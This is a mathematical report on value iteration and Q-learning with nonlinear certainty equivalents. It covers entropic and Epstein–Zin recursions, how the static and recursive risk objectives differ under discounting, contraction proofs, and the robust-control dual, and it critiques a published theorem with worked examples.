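# Value iteration and Q-learning with nonlinear certainty equivalents

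## What is a certainty equivalent, and where does it enter the Bellman equation?

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone ranks equal to a gamble. A person who would trade a coin flip between 1 and 2 for a guaranteed 1.38, but for nothing less, has a certainty equivalent of 1.38 for that flip. Most of the theory of sequential decisions values an uncertain future by its average, which is the certainty equivalent for an agent who is indifferent to risk. Economists, control theorists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) have replaced the average with other certainty equivalents so that the agent can dislike risk itself. This changes only one term of the Bellman equation, but nearly every algorithm in the field is based on that equation, and the usual proofs that those algorithms find its solution rely on properties of the average.

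### The ordinary case

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In state s, an agent picks an action a, receives a reward u(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discounted return is the sum u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value function v(s) is the highest expected discounted return any policy can achieve from s, and the Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards.

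The value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of { u(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] }

The unknown v appears on both sides of the equation. Value iteration solves the equation by starting with any guess for v, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. If T denotes the operation of computing the right-hand side, the solution is a fixed point of T, a function that T leaves unchanged.

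The repetition works because of Banach's contraction theorem. Suppose an operator on a complete space, such as the space of bounded functions, multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most some δ < 1. Then it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2024), in *Stochastic dynamic programming under recursive Epstein-Zin preferences*, state that the error after n rounds, measured as the distance to the fixed point, is at most δⁿ/(1−δ) times the length of the first step.

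The ordinary Bellman operator meets the condition with δ = γ under the sup norm, which measures distance as the largest gap between two value functions over all states. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their averages over next states also differ by at most d. Discounting reduces this bound to γd, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a first guess of zero, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 after 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and after 917 rounds at γ = 0.99.

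Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them and corrects its estimate after each observed transition from s to s′:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + λ [ u(s,a) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here λ is a small step size. The bracket is noisy because it uses a single draw of s′, but its average over draws equals the exact Bellman correction. If the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the noise averages out and Q converges to the fixed point because of the contraction. Q-learning therefore relies on both the contraction and the linearity of the expectation, which makes a single draw an unbiased estimate.

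### One coin flip, four answers

Backus, Routledge and Zin (2004), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, define the certainty equivalent as the certain consequence that gives the same utility as a risky set of consequences. They like this form because it expresses utility in units of payoff, and because the certainty equivalent of a sure thing is the thing itself, so the cost of risk is the mean minus the certainty equivalent.

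The usual recipe starts from an increasing function U and sets

M(V) = U⁻¹( E[U(V)] )

that is, bend each outcome through U, average, and undo the bending. A straight-line U returns the plain expectation. A concave U gives bad outcomes more pull than good ones. Taking U(x) = −exp(−θx) produces the entropic certainty equivalent, M(V) = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θV)], where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. Taking U(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α) produces the power certainty equivalent, M(V) = (E[V^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α)), which needs positive V and α other than 1.

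For the fair coin flip between 1 and 2, which has a mean of 1.5, the entropic form at θ = 1 gives −ln[(e⁻¹ + e⁻²)/2] = −ln 0.2516, or about 1.380. The power form at α = 2 averages the reciprocals 1 and 0.5 to get 0.75, then takes the reciprocal of that average, which is about 1.333.

| Certainty equivalent | Lower risk aversion | Higher risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic | 1.380 (θ = 1) | 1.137 (θ = 5) |
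| Power | 1.333 (α = 2) | 1.171 (α = 5) |

As θ or α grows without limit, both forms approach 1, the worst outcome. As either parameter goes to zero, they return to 1.5.

People often read the entropic form as "mean minus θ/2 times the variance". This formula is exact when V is normally distributed. QuantEcon's *Nonlinear Valuation*, a textbook chapter by Thomas Sargent and John Stachurski, includes it with the sign of θ reversed. For the coin, whose variance is 0.25, the formula gives 1.375 at θ = 1, which is close to the exact value. At θ = 5 it gives 0.875, which is below the worst possible outcome, so the formula is not useful when risk aversion is strong.

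The entropic and power forms also react differently when the stakes change. Adding 10 to both outcomes raises the entropic value at θ = 1 by exactly 10, to 11.380. The power value at α = 2 becomes 11.478, almost the mean, because under the power form a gamble of fixed size matters less to a richer agent. Multiplying both outcomes by 10 multiplies the power value by exactly 10, to 13.33, but the entropic value becomes 10.69, barely above the worst case. Rescaling the rewards of an MDP therefore changes how cautious an entropic agent is. This means θ has units and is hard to interpret without the reward scale, whereas α carries over between scales. For the same reason, the convergence proofs are better suited to measuring distance by absolute gaps for the entropic form and by ratios for the power form.

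### The general recursion

To put a certainty equivalent into the Bellman equation, separate the two things the right-hand side does. It summarises the uncertain next value in one number, and it combines that number with the current reward. Call the summary M and the combining function W, the aggregator. Then

v(s) = max over a of W( u(s,a), M(v)(s,a) )

where M(v)(s,a) is the certainty equivalent of v(s′) when s′ follows P(·|s,a). Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, set up the problem in this form, and the familiar models drop out as choices of W and M:

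| Model | W(x, y) | M(V) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted reward | x + γy | E[V] |
| Entropic recursion | x + γy | −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θV)] |
| Epstein–Zin recursion | [(1−γ)x^(1−1/ψ) + γy^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)) | (E[V^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α)) |

The aggregator in the Epstein–Zin row is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, which requires positive rewards. Its parameter ψ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. If the payoff to waiting rises by 1 percent, the agent raises the ratio of later to present consumption by ψ percent. An aggregator from one row can also be used with the M from another. For example, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's 2026 paper is about the CES aggregator with the entropic M.

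In the ordinary model, v is defined as the expected value of an explicit sum, and the Bellman equation follows from that definition. With a nonlinear M or W, there is generally no such sum, so the recursion itself has to define lifetime value. As QuantEcon warns, a recursion may have no solution (v = v + 1 has none), and if it has several, the model does not determine the agent's preferences. Lifetime value is therefore well defined only if the recursion has exactly one solution.

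Estimating the certainty equivalent from samples can also introduce bias. Applying the entropic formula to a single observed outcome of the coin returns that outcome unchanged, because the logarithm cancels the exponential. Averaging the results over many flips therefore gives 1.5 instead of the correct 1.380. Peng and Guo (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, count this bias among the main reasons such problems are hard to solve numerically.

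The recursion applies M at every step to the value from the next step onward. Applying M once, to the total discounted return, is a different objective and generally leads to different behaviour.

### Why anyone would want a separate M and W

An ordinary MDP can already represent dislike of risk over consumption c by maximising the expected discounted sum of a concave reward, such as c^(1−α)/(1−α). But this reward penalises variation across random outcomes and variation across dates by the same amount, because probabilities and discount weights enter the sum in the same way. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak give this as the main complaint against additive utility, since it forces the elasticity of substitution between dates, ψ, to be the reciprocal of relative risk aversion, α. An agent with α = 5 must have ψ = 0.2, even if saving data suggest a different value.

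The numbers 1 and 2 show the tie. Put them on two sides of a fair coin, and at α = 5 the power form makes the gamble worth 1.171. Now remove the coin: the agent gets 1 today and a constant 2 on every later date, with γ = 0.5 so that today and the future weigh the same. The CES aggregator at ψ = 0.2 performs the identical calculation and returns 1.171 again. Under additive utility the two figures cannot come apart. Under Epstein–Zin, one can hold α at 5 and raise ψ to 2, and the coin is still worth 1.171 while the rising stream is worth 1.457. That agent is wary of gambles and relaxed about waiting. Setting α = 1/ψ brings the old model back. For a fixed policy, raising both sides of the recursion to the power 1−α leaves

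v(s)^(1−α) = (1−γ)u(s,a)^(1−α) + γ E[v(s′)^(1−α)]

which is an ordinary discounted expectation in the variable v^(1−α).

Additive utility has another limitation, which QuantEcon illustrates with a job offer. A new employee can have either one lottery on the first day that fixes the daily wage for life, at 10,000 or 1, or a fresh lottery every day. Expected discounted utility ranks these options equal for any utility function, because the odds are the same on each day taken alone, but most people would not be indifferent. The entropic recursion gives the two options different values. Suppose the wages are 1 or 2, with γ = 0.9 and θ = 1. Just before the first draw, the lifetime lottery is a coin flip between a value of 10 and a value of 20, and its certainty equivalent is 10.69. The daily lottery has a value m that satisfies m = 1.380 + 0.9m, so m = 13.80. The expected discounted sum of wages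 is 15 for both.

Separating attitudes to risk and time makes the agent care about when it learns things. An Epstein–Zin agent with α above 1/ψ prefers to hear the outcome of a lottery early even if it can do nothing with the news. Ren and Stachurski (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, call this the most empirically relevant case, so economists who fit these models to data mostly accept the preference for early news as a side effect. Together, α and ψ fix the agent's attitudes to risk, delay and early news, so a modeller can't set the last one independently. According to Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, no existing model combines consistent plans over time, indifference to when uncertainty resolves, and separate attitudes to time and risk, although they derive conditions under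 which one older preference structure does so in a consumption and portfolio problem.

### Where the recursion came from

In this line of work, the aggregator came before the certainty equivalent and was first used in a setting without risk. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about preferences over infinite consumption programs, including continuity and stationarity, imply impatience for at least some broad classes of programs. According to Backus and colleagues, his conditions lead to the form U(from today) = W(u(today), U(from tomorrow)), where W is the aggregator and the discount factor may vary with the level of utility.

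A similar idea developed separately in dynamic programming. Discounted problems date from the work of Bellman and Shapley in the 1950s, and Bertsekas's *Abstract Dynamic Programming* credits the general sup-norm contraction model to Denardo in 1967. Denardo left the right-hand side of the Bellman equation unspecified and asked only what properties it must have. If it is a contraction, a fixed-point argument shows that the equation has a unique solution. If it is also monotone, meaning that a better future never lowers present value, that solution is the optimal return. He proposed computing good policies by successive approximation (value iteration), mathematical programming or a version of policy improvement.

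Kreps and Porteus (1978) introduced risk in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*. They axiomatised the choices of people who distinguish lotteries by when the uncertainty resolves, and showed that no single cardinal utility function over the payoffs can represent such choices. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, Kreps and Porteus (1979) applied these preferences to sequential decision problems with a finite horizon. Epstein and Zin in 1989, and Weil around the same time, developed the constant-elasticity version now used in macroeconomics and finance. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak describe Epstein and Zin's framework as a stochastic extension of Koopmans' deterministic recursion. The step-by-step entropic form came from control theory, where Hansen and Sargent applied it to a linear-quadratic problem in 1995.

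### Notation

These literatures share few symbols, and some of the clashes are dangerous. From here on γ is the discount factor, θ the entropic risk parameter (positive for risk aversion), α relative risk aversion, and ψ the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The conversions for three of the works above are:

| Quantity | Symbol | Ren and Stachurski | QuantEcon | Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2026 |
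|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | γ | β | β | β |
| Entropic risk parameter | θ | θ | −θ | −r |
| Relative risk aversion | α | γ | 1 − γ | not used |
| Elasticity of substitution | ψ | 1/ρ | 1/(1 − α) | 1/(1 − p) |

QuantEcon's sample Epstein–Zin program sets β = 0.99, α = 0.75 and γ = −2, which in this report's notation are γ = 0.99, ψ = 4 and α = 3. Ren and Stachurski also reuse θ for the ratio (1−γ)/(1−ρ) in their Epstein–Zin section. β is the symbol most likely to cause confusion. It is the discount factor in the economics papers, but several papers on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning use it for the risk parameter θ, some with the sign reversed. A larger β can therefore mean that the agent is more patient, more cautious or less cautious, depending on the paper.

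## Is adjusting for risk at every step the same as adjusting once for the total?

With exponential utility, adjusting for risk at every step (the recursive objective) is equivalent to adjusting the total discounted return once (the static objective) when the discount factor γ is 1, but generally not when γ is below 1. Papers describe both objectives as entropic or exponential-utility optimisation in discounted MDPs, and a theorem from 2026 mistakenly equates them.

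### What discounting changes

Take a fixed policy, so that there is no maximum to carry along, and write M(X; θ) for the entropic certainty equivalent of X at risk aversion θ. The recursive value v and the static value J are

v(s) = u(s) + γ M( v(s′); θ )

J(s; θ) = M( u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + … ; θ )

The static value also obeys a recursion, which follows from three properties of the entropic form:

- Adding a sure amount c to a gamble adds c to its certainty equivalent.
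- Adjusting in two rounds, first for the risk that remains after the agent sees s′ and then for s′ itself, gives the same result as adjusting once.
- Shrinking a gamble by γ has the same effect as shrinking risk aversion and then discounting: M(γX; θ) = γ M(X; γθ).

Taking out u₀, then γ, and splitting what remains at s′ gives

J(s; θ) = u(s) + γ M( J(s′; γθ); γθ )

This is the equation for v with one change: risk aversion drops from θ to γθ. It drops again at every later step, so the static agent applies risk aversion θγᵗ to value from date t on, while the recursive agent applies θ throughout. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, treat the static problem as a system of equations on the grid θ, γθ, γ²θ and so on. (Their γ is −θ here, and their β is the discount factor.)

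Risk aversion fades because discounting makes distant gambles small, and an entropic agent is nearly risk-neutral toward small gambles. With γ = 1, risk aversion does not fade and the two equations are identical, provided the total is finite.

The agreement at γ = 1 is special to the entropic form. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2024), in *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*, claim it for all optimized certainty equivalents, a family that also includes CVaR, the average outcome in the worst fraction τ of cases. This claim is too broad, as an example with τ = ½ and two coins that each pay 0 or 1 with equal odds shows. The worst half of the totals consists of 0 (probability ¼) and half of the cases that total 1 (another ¼), so the static CVaR is 0.5. Step by step, the second coin is worth 0 whatever the first one paid, and then the first is worth 0 too. The stepwise value is therefore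 0, which differs from the static value because CVaR lacks the two-round property.

### A coin flip two steps away

An agent starts in s0 and always moves to s1. From there it moves, with equal probability, to a state that gives a reward of +10 or one that gives −10. All other rewards are zero, and γ = 0.9.

Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, measure results on an exponential scale, where lower is better. With k for their risk parameter, the static quantity is X = E[exp(−k × discounted return)], and the recursive quantity x solves

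x(s) = exp(−k u(s)) E[ x(s′)^γ ]

Taking −(1/k) ln of X gives the static value at risk aversion k, and doing the same to x gives the recursive value at θ = γk. Both values are in units of reward. The example uses k = 0.1, so θ = 0.09.

We compute the recursive quantity backwards. After the last reward, x = 1. In the two reward states, x is e⁻¹ and e¹. In s1, it is the average of e^(−0.9) and e^(0.9), which is cosh(0.9) ≈ 1.433. In s0, it is cosh(0.9)^0.9 ≈ 1.382.

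The static calculation takes one line. Seen from s0, the discounted return is +8.1 or −8.1, so X = cosh(0.81) ≈ 1.346.

In units of reward, the flip is worth −3.238 to the recursive agent and −2.974 to the static one. Both agents discount it by 0.81. The recursive agent applies risk aversion 0.09, and the static agent applies 0.081. From s1 the two agree, because both apply 0.09 to a flip one step away. The gap opens as the flip moves further off. The table gives its certainty equivalent before discounting:

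| Steps until the flip pays | Recursive | Static |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| 2 | −4.00 | −3.67 |
| 5 | −4.00 | −2.80 |
| 10 | −4.00 | −1.71 |
| 20 | −4.00 | −0.61 |

### A theorem that equates the two

In Theorem 2.2, Thoppe and colleagues claim that x = X for every stationary policy, and that the greedy policy derived from the optimal x also minimises X among stationary policies. The example above has only one policy, and the two values are 1.382 and 1.346, so the first claim is false as stated. This criticism is original to this report. The theorem also seems to conflict with the paper's introduction, which distinguishes the recursion, taken from Porteus (1975), from objectives that exponentiate the discounted return directly.

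The proof tries to show both X ≤ x and x ≤ X. The argument for X ≤ x is sound. Raising to the power γ is a concave operation, so by Jensen's inequality E[Y^γ] ≤ (E[Y])^γ for any positive Y. Let Y be the exponentiated return from the next state on. Then

X(s) ≤ exp(−k u(s)) E[ X(s′)^γ ]

and applying the recursion again and again carries the right-hand side up to x.

The argument for x ≤ X uses Jensen's inequality in the same direction, and there it doesn't help. It bounds x(s) by exp(−k u(s)) (E[x(s′)])^γ, inserts the same kind of bound for x(s′), and concludes that "continuing in this way" leads to X. But each use of the inequality moves a power from inside an expectation to outside it, which makes the bound larger. In X all the powers are inside, and getting them back there would need the opposite inequality. In the coin example, the valid version of this chain gives x(s0) ≤ cosh(1)^0.81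 ≈ 1.421. That is true, but it can't show that x(s0) is at most 1.346. (The printed proof also has the exponent γ after the substitution, where it should be γ².)

The claim about the greedy policy also fails. If the agent can also choose in s0 to lose 3.1 at once and receive zero from then on, that option scores e^0.31 ≈ 1.363 on the exponential scale. The greedy policy for the recursion takes this sure loss (1.363 against 1.382 for the flip), while the policy that minimises X takes the flip (1.346 against 1.363 for the sure loss). Both policies are stationary.

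A search found only the May 2026 text and no correction. Much of the paper still holds, however. The recursion is a contraction and has one fixed point. Choosing the best action is never worse than following a given policy π, so the optimal x satisfies x ≤ F(x), where F is the recursion under π. Repeating that step shows that the optimal x is at most the fixed point for π. The greedy policy is therefore optimal for the recursive objective, and the paper's learning algorithms have the right target for that objective. But their output can't be interpreted as the expected exponential utility of the total return.

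### The gap is the price of late news

Suppose the agent instead learns the outcome of the coin flip on leaving s0, one step earlier, but the ±10 still arrives at the same date. The distribution of the return is unchanged, so the static value stays at −2.974. The recursive value rises from −3.238 to exactly the static value.

The recursive agent would therefore give up as much as 0.264 today, about 3 percent of the discounted stake, to get the news one step sooner, even though it can't act on it. If the news comes late, the agent applies the certainty equivalent to a gamble of ±10 and then discounts the result twice. If it comes early, the agent first discounts the stakes to ±9, which makes the risk penalty smaller.

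For any θ above 0 and any γ below 1, M(γX; θ) is at least γ M(X; θ), so a risk-averse recursive agent never prefers to learn outcomes later. If θ is negative, the agent is risk-seeking and the inequality reverses, so it never prefers to learn them earlier. When γ = 1, timing doesn't matter. In the Epstein–Zin recursion, the timing preference depends on both ψ and α, but in the entropic recursion with an additive aggregator, it follows from discounting and risk aversion alone.

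This also explains when x and X coincide for a given policy: they do if the first transition settles all the uncertainty.

### Policies that need a clock

An agent with constant θ faces the same problem every time it returns to a state, so one rule for each state is enough. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that the recursive objective has a stationary optimal policy under standard continuity conditions. The static agent becomes less cautious over time, so its best action in a given state can change.

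Their survey illustrates this with an example from Jaquette (1976), *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*. Every second period the agent picks one of two gambles. The bold one is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, for a mean of 2. The cautious one is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 1.4. With γ = ½ and θ = 1, the recursive agent picks the cautious gamble every time, for a total value of about 1.40. The static agent picks the cautious gamble once and the bold one ever after, because it prefers the bold gamble whenever the discount weight is below about 0.456, and the weight has already fallen to a quarter by the second choice, two periods later.

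A switch like this can take much longer to happen. In a small problem from Thoppe and colleagues, the agent can play safe, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves it where it is, or take a risk, which gives a reward of 1 but has a 1 percent chance of sending it to a state where the reward is −10 at every step for ever. With γ = 0.9, those negative rewards have a discounted total of −100. A risk-neutral agent takes the risk. A recursive agent with θ = 0.1 values the risk at −47.59 and always plays safe. A static agent with the same risk aversion on the first step (k = 1/9), working backwards through the fading risk levels, plans to play safe at dates 0 to 37 and take the risk at every date from 38 on.

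Each static plan eventually follows a fixed policy. Jaquette proved that the static entropic objective always has such an "ultimately stationary" optimal policy if the state space is finite. Bäuerle and colleagues give a new proof, after finding a false inequality in an earlier one. For finite state and action sets, they show that a single stationary policy is optimal for all risk aversion levels close enough to zero. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of θ, so it can't change sign infinitely often near zero, and there are only finitely many stationary policies to compare. The agent's risk aversion at step t is θγᵗ, which shrinks towards zero, so it reaches that range after finitely many steps. Multiplying the initial θ by γ removes one step from the opening phase, before the policy becomes fixed, so at γ = 0.9 halving θ shortens a long opening phase by six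 or seven steps. With infinitely many states, there may be no ultimately stationary optimal policy.

The static objective is therefore harder to optimise, but still manageable. For a general utility function, the agent must track both the reward it has accumulated and the current discount weight. With exponential utility, it needs to track only the time step. Chung and Sobel (1987), in *Discounted MDP's*, derived fixed-point theorems for the whole distribution of the discounted return. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, developed a dynamic program for the static entropic objective, using a value function whose risk level changes with time. For CVaR, optimal policies in discounted problems must depend on the history, according to Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément in *Optimality of Stationary Policies in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR*.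 They propose dropping discounting, which restores stationary optimal policies for EVaR, a risk measure closely related to the entropic one.

### Will the agent stick to its plan?

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time-consistent if, at every stage and given the history, the rest of the policy is still optimal. Policies that are optimal for a recursive objective are time-consistent by construction. Policies that are optimal for the static entropic objective are time-consistent only without discounting, as *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) also notes.

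The safe-or-risky problem is an example of this failure. At date 38 the agent is still in its starting state, and its original plan is to start taking the risk. But if it solves the problem again with its original risk aversion, the new plan is to play safe for another 38 dates. An agent that keeps replanning this way never takes the risk, so it behaves like the recursive agent.

That failure occurs only if the agent resets its risk aversion. If it instead uses θγᵗ at date t, as the static recursion prescribes, the original plan remains optimal. An agent can therefore follow a static plan consistently if it remembers when it made the plan. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, the 2026 work on statistical robustness constructs step-by-step risk measures that make the policy time-consistent. Consistency alone is thus a weak argument for the entropic recursion with constant θ,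 because many other behaviours are also time-consistent under a suitable objective.

### Choosing between them

Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, treat the choice between the static and recursive objectives as a modelling decision. They grant that the static objective is often easier to interpret, since it measures the risk of a whole trajectory. But they worry that it may let the agent pass through high-risk states as long as the total looks acceptable, which some safety-critical applications can't allow. The recursive objective discourages entering such states at every step, and they describe the resulting caution as either desirable or "overly conservative depending on the application". They repeat this assessment for the wider family of optimized certainty equivalents in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning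 with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026). (The β in the 2025 paper is θ here.)

For exponential utility, the claim that the recursive agent is too cautious has some mathematical support. The half of Theorem 2.2 that still holds implies that, when the two agents have the same risk aversion on the first step, the recursive agent never values a policy more highly than the static agent does. In the table, the recursive agent deducts 4.00 for a flip twenty steps away, and the static agent deducts 0.61. Whether 4.00 is too much depends on what the rewards represent. If they are payments into an account and only the final discounted balance matters, the static figure is the relevant one, and the recursive agent gives up reward to avoid a risk that barely affects the balance. If the agent has to live through the loss, a deduction that shrinks merely because the loss is far away looks too small,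 and the static agent's switch to the risky action at date 38 looks reckless.

Lowering θ makes the recursive agent less cautious about flips at every distance. With θ = 0.0122, it would deduct as much as the static agent for a flip twenty steps away, but only 0.61 for a flip on the next step, where the static agent deducts 4.00.

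## Why does value iteration converge under exponential utility?

Value iteration converges for the recursive entropic objective with the same guaranteed rate as in the risk-neutral case, however large θ is. The usual convergence proof relies on only two properties of the average, and the entropic certainty equivalent has both.

### The proof

Let M be any certainty equivalent with these properties:

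- Monotonicity: if V ≤ W in every outcome, then M(V) ≤ M(W).
- Translation: M(V + c) = M(V) + c for every constant c.

Write T for the operator (Tv)(s) = max over a of { u(s,a) + γM(v)(s,a) }. Take two bounded guesses v and w, and let d be the largest gap between them over all states. Then in every state

w − d ≤ v ≤ w + d

Apply M to all three terms. Monotonicity preserves the order and translation takes the constant outside, so for every state and action

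M(w)(s,a) − d ≤ M(v)(s,a) ≤ M(w)(s,a) + d

The two certainty equivalents therefore differ by at most d. Multiplying by γ reduces the bound to γd, and adding the same reward to both sides doesn't change it. Maximizing over actions doesn't increase it either, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most γd in each entry, their maxima also differ by at most γd. So ‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖ in the sup norm. With bounded rewards, T also maps bounded functions to bounded functions. By Banach's theorem, T then has exactly one bounded fixed point, and value iteration converges to it from any bounded start. The same proof works for Q-functions.

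The argument is old. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses it for general risk measures, and *Minimax representation of nonexpansive functions and application to zero-sum recursive games* (2016) credits Blackwell (1965) and Crandall and Tartar (1980) with recognising early the importance of these two properties in dynamic programming.

*The Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Homogeneous, Monotone Functions* cites Crandall and Tartar's observation that a map with the translation property is monotone if and only if it never increases sup-norm distances. To see why monotonicity is necessary, suppose M has the translation property and never increases distances. Let V ≤ W, and let b be the largest value of W − V. Then W − b/2 is within b/2 of V everywhere, so M(W − b/2) ≥ M(V) − b/2. By the translation property, the left side equals M(W) − b/2, and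 so M(W) ≥ M(V).

### Checking the entropic form, and every OCE

The entropic certainty equivalent, −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θV)], is monotone for θ > 0 because raising V lowers exp(−θV) and its expectation, and −(1/θ) ln reverses the order again. Adding a constant c to V multiplies the expectation by e^(−θc), so the certainty equivalent also rises by c. Both properties also hold for θ < 0, so the proof doesn't require concavity and covers risk-seeking agents too.

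An optimized certainty equivalent is the supremum over η of η + E[U(X − η)], where U is a concave, non-decreasing utility. It is monotone because U is non-decreasing. It also satisfies translation, meaning that adding a constant c to X raises it by c. Substituting η′ = η − c shows this, since the expression for X + c becomes c + η′ + E[U(X − η′)]. The same substitution works for every member of the family, including the risk-averse entropic form and CVaR.

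Mortensen and Talebi prove the contraction for the whole family, but they attribute the decisive step to "monotonicity and consistency", where consistency means M(c) = c. Those two properties aren't enough, because the power certainty equivalent has both but lacks the translation property. Every OCE has the translation property, so their lemma is correct and only the stated reason needs changing.

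### How many rounds it takes

The contraction factor is γ for every θ. No smaller factor is possible, because if two guesses differ by the same constant c in every state, they differ by exactly γc after one round.

For rewards in [0,1] and a first guess of zero, Mortensen and Talebi show that the Q-function is within ε of the optimum after

k ≥ ln( 1/((1−γ)ε) ) / ln(1/γ)

rounds. The formula follows from the contraction. The optimal values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the first guess is off by at most 1/(1−γ), and each round multiplies that bound by γ. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that gives ln(1000)/0.10536 ≈ 65.6, or the same 66 rounds as for the ordinary Bellman equation.

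A better first guess saves a few rounds. In their paper on optimized certainty equivalents, Mortensen and Talebi start from the middle of the possible range, 1/(2(1−γ)), which halves the initial error bound and reduces the number of rounds to 59. If the estimates start from zero and rewards are non-negative, the estimates never fall from one round to the next, so each is a lower bound on the true value.

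A good policy takes longer to guarantee than a good value estimate. Suppose v̄ is within ε of the optimal v*, and let G be the recursion for the policy that is greedy with respect to v̄. Using the two properties repeatedly gives

v* = Tv* ≤ Tv̄ + γε = Gv̄ + γε ≤ Gv* + 2γε

If D is the most by which the greedy policy's value v_G falls below v*, then Gv* ≤ v_G + γD. So D ≤ γD + 2γε, where ε is the error in the values, and D is at most 2γε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, this bound is 18ε. Mortensen and Talebi allow for this with a second count of rounds. By that count, 94 rounds starting from values of zero guarantee a policy within 0.01 of optimal.

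Estimating the transition probabilities from samples is a separate problem, and there θ matters a great deal.

### Risk aversion as pessimistic odds

It may seem odd that an agent can become far more cautious without slowing the algorithm. The derivative of M explains it. Raising the value of a next state s′ by a small amount raises M(V) by that amount times

P̃(s′) = P(s′) exp(−θV(s′)) / E[exp(−θV)]

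These weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they are transition probabilities, tilted towards bad outcomes. For a fixed policy, the derivative of T is γP̃, where P̃ is the reweighted transition matrix. Increasing θ moves weight towards the worse states but leaves the total at 1, so the derivative has size γ in the sup norm for every θ. The weights are non-negative because of monotonicity and sum to 1 because of translation, the two properties used in the proof.

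The same weights give a second formula for M. For any alternative distribution P̂, let KL(P̂‖P) = Σ P̂ ln(P̂/P) be its relative entropy, which is zero if P̂ equals P and positive otherwise. Substituting the definition of P̃ into KL(P̂‖P̃) and dividing by θ gives

(1/θ) KL(P̂‖P̃) = E_P̂[V] + (1/θ) KL(P̂‖P) − M(V)

The left side is never negative, and it is zero only at P̂ = P̃. Therefore

M(V) = min over P̂ of { E_P̂[V] + (1/θ) KL(P̂‖P) }

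The entropic value is the minimum, over alternative probabilities, of the expected value plus a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. The penalty is 1/θ per unit of relative entropy, so a more risk-averse agent considers larger departures. For the fair coin between 1 and 2 at θ = 1, the minimising probabilities put 0.731 on the outcome 1. The expected value falls to 1.269 and the penalty adds 0.111, which gives 1.380, as before.

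The tilt can be strong. In the safe-or-risky problem of Thoppe and colleagues, with θ = 0.1, the minimising odds raise the chance of landing in the state worth −100 from 1 percent to 99.6 percent. The expected next value under those odds is −99.55, and adding the charge of 45.56 gives a certainty equivalent of −53.99. Discounting this by 0.9 and adding the reward of 1 gives the −47.59 from the previous section.

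### The link to robust control

Putting the dual formula into the Bellman equation gives

v(s) = max over a, min over P̂ of { u(s,a) + γE_P̂[v(s′)] + (γ/θ) KL(P̂‖P(·|s,a)) }

This describes a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent then picks the transition probabilities, subject to a penalty. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, call this a soft robust MDP and prove that its values equal those of the risk-sensitive MDP for convex risk measures generally, including the entropic form. (Their β is θ here, and their risk measure is −M.) The opponent may change the probabilities over time, but they find that one fixed set for each state and action is enough to reach the minimum.

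Their equivalence depends on how the recursion handles randomised policies. Zhang and colleagues apply M separately to each action and then average over actions in the ordinary way, so the agent's own randomisation carries no risk penalty. The older Markov risk measures handle randomised policies differently, and the uncertainty set in the matching robust problem then generally depends on the policy. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies, including the greedy ones that value iteration returns.

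A standard robust MDP lets the opponent choose any probabilities within a given set without penalty, and none outside it. CVaR has this form, with an opponent who may multiply any outcome's probability by up to 1/τ. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite a dual for all optimized certainty equivalents, in which a general divergence replaces relative entropy. The CVaR problem is called sa-rectangular in the robust literature because the opponent chooses separately for each state-action pair. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how this separation lets adapted versions of the classical fixed-point algorithms compute optimal policies.

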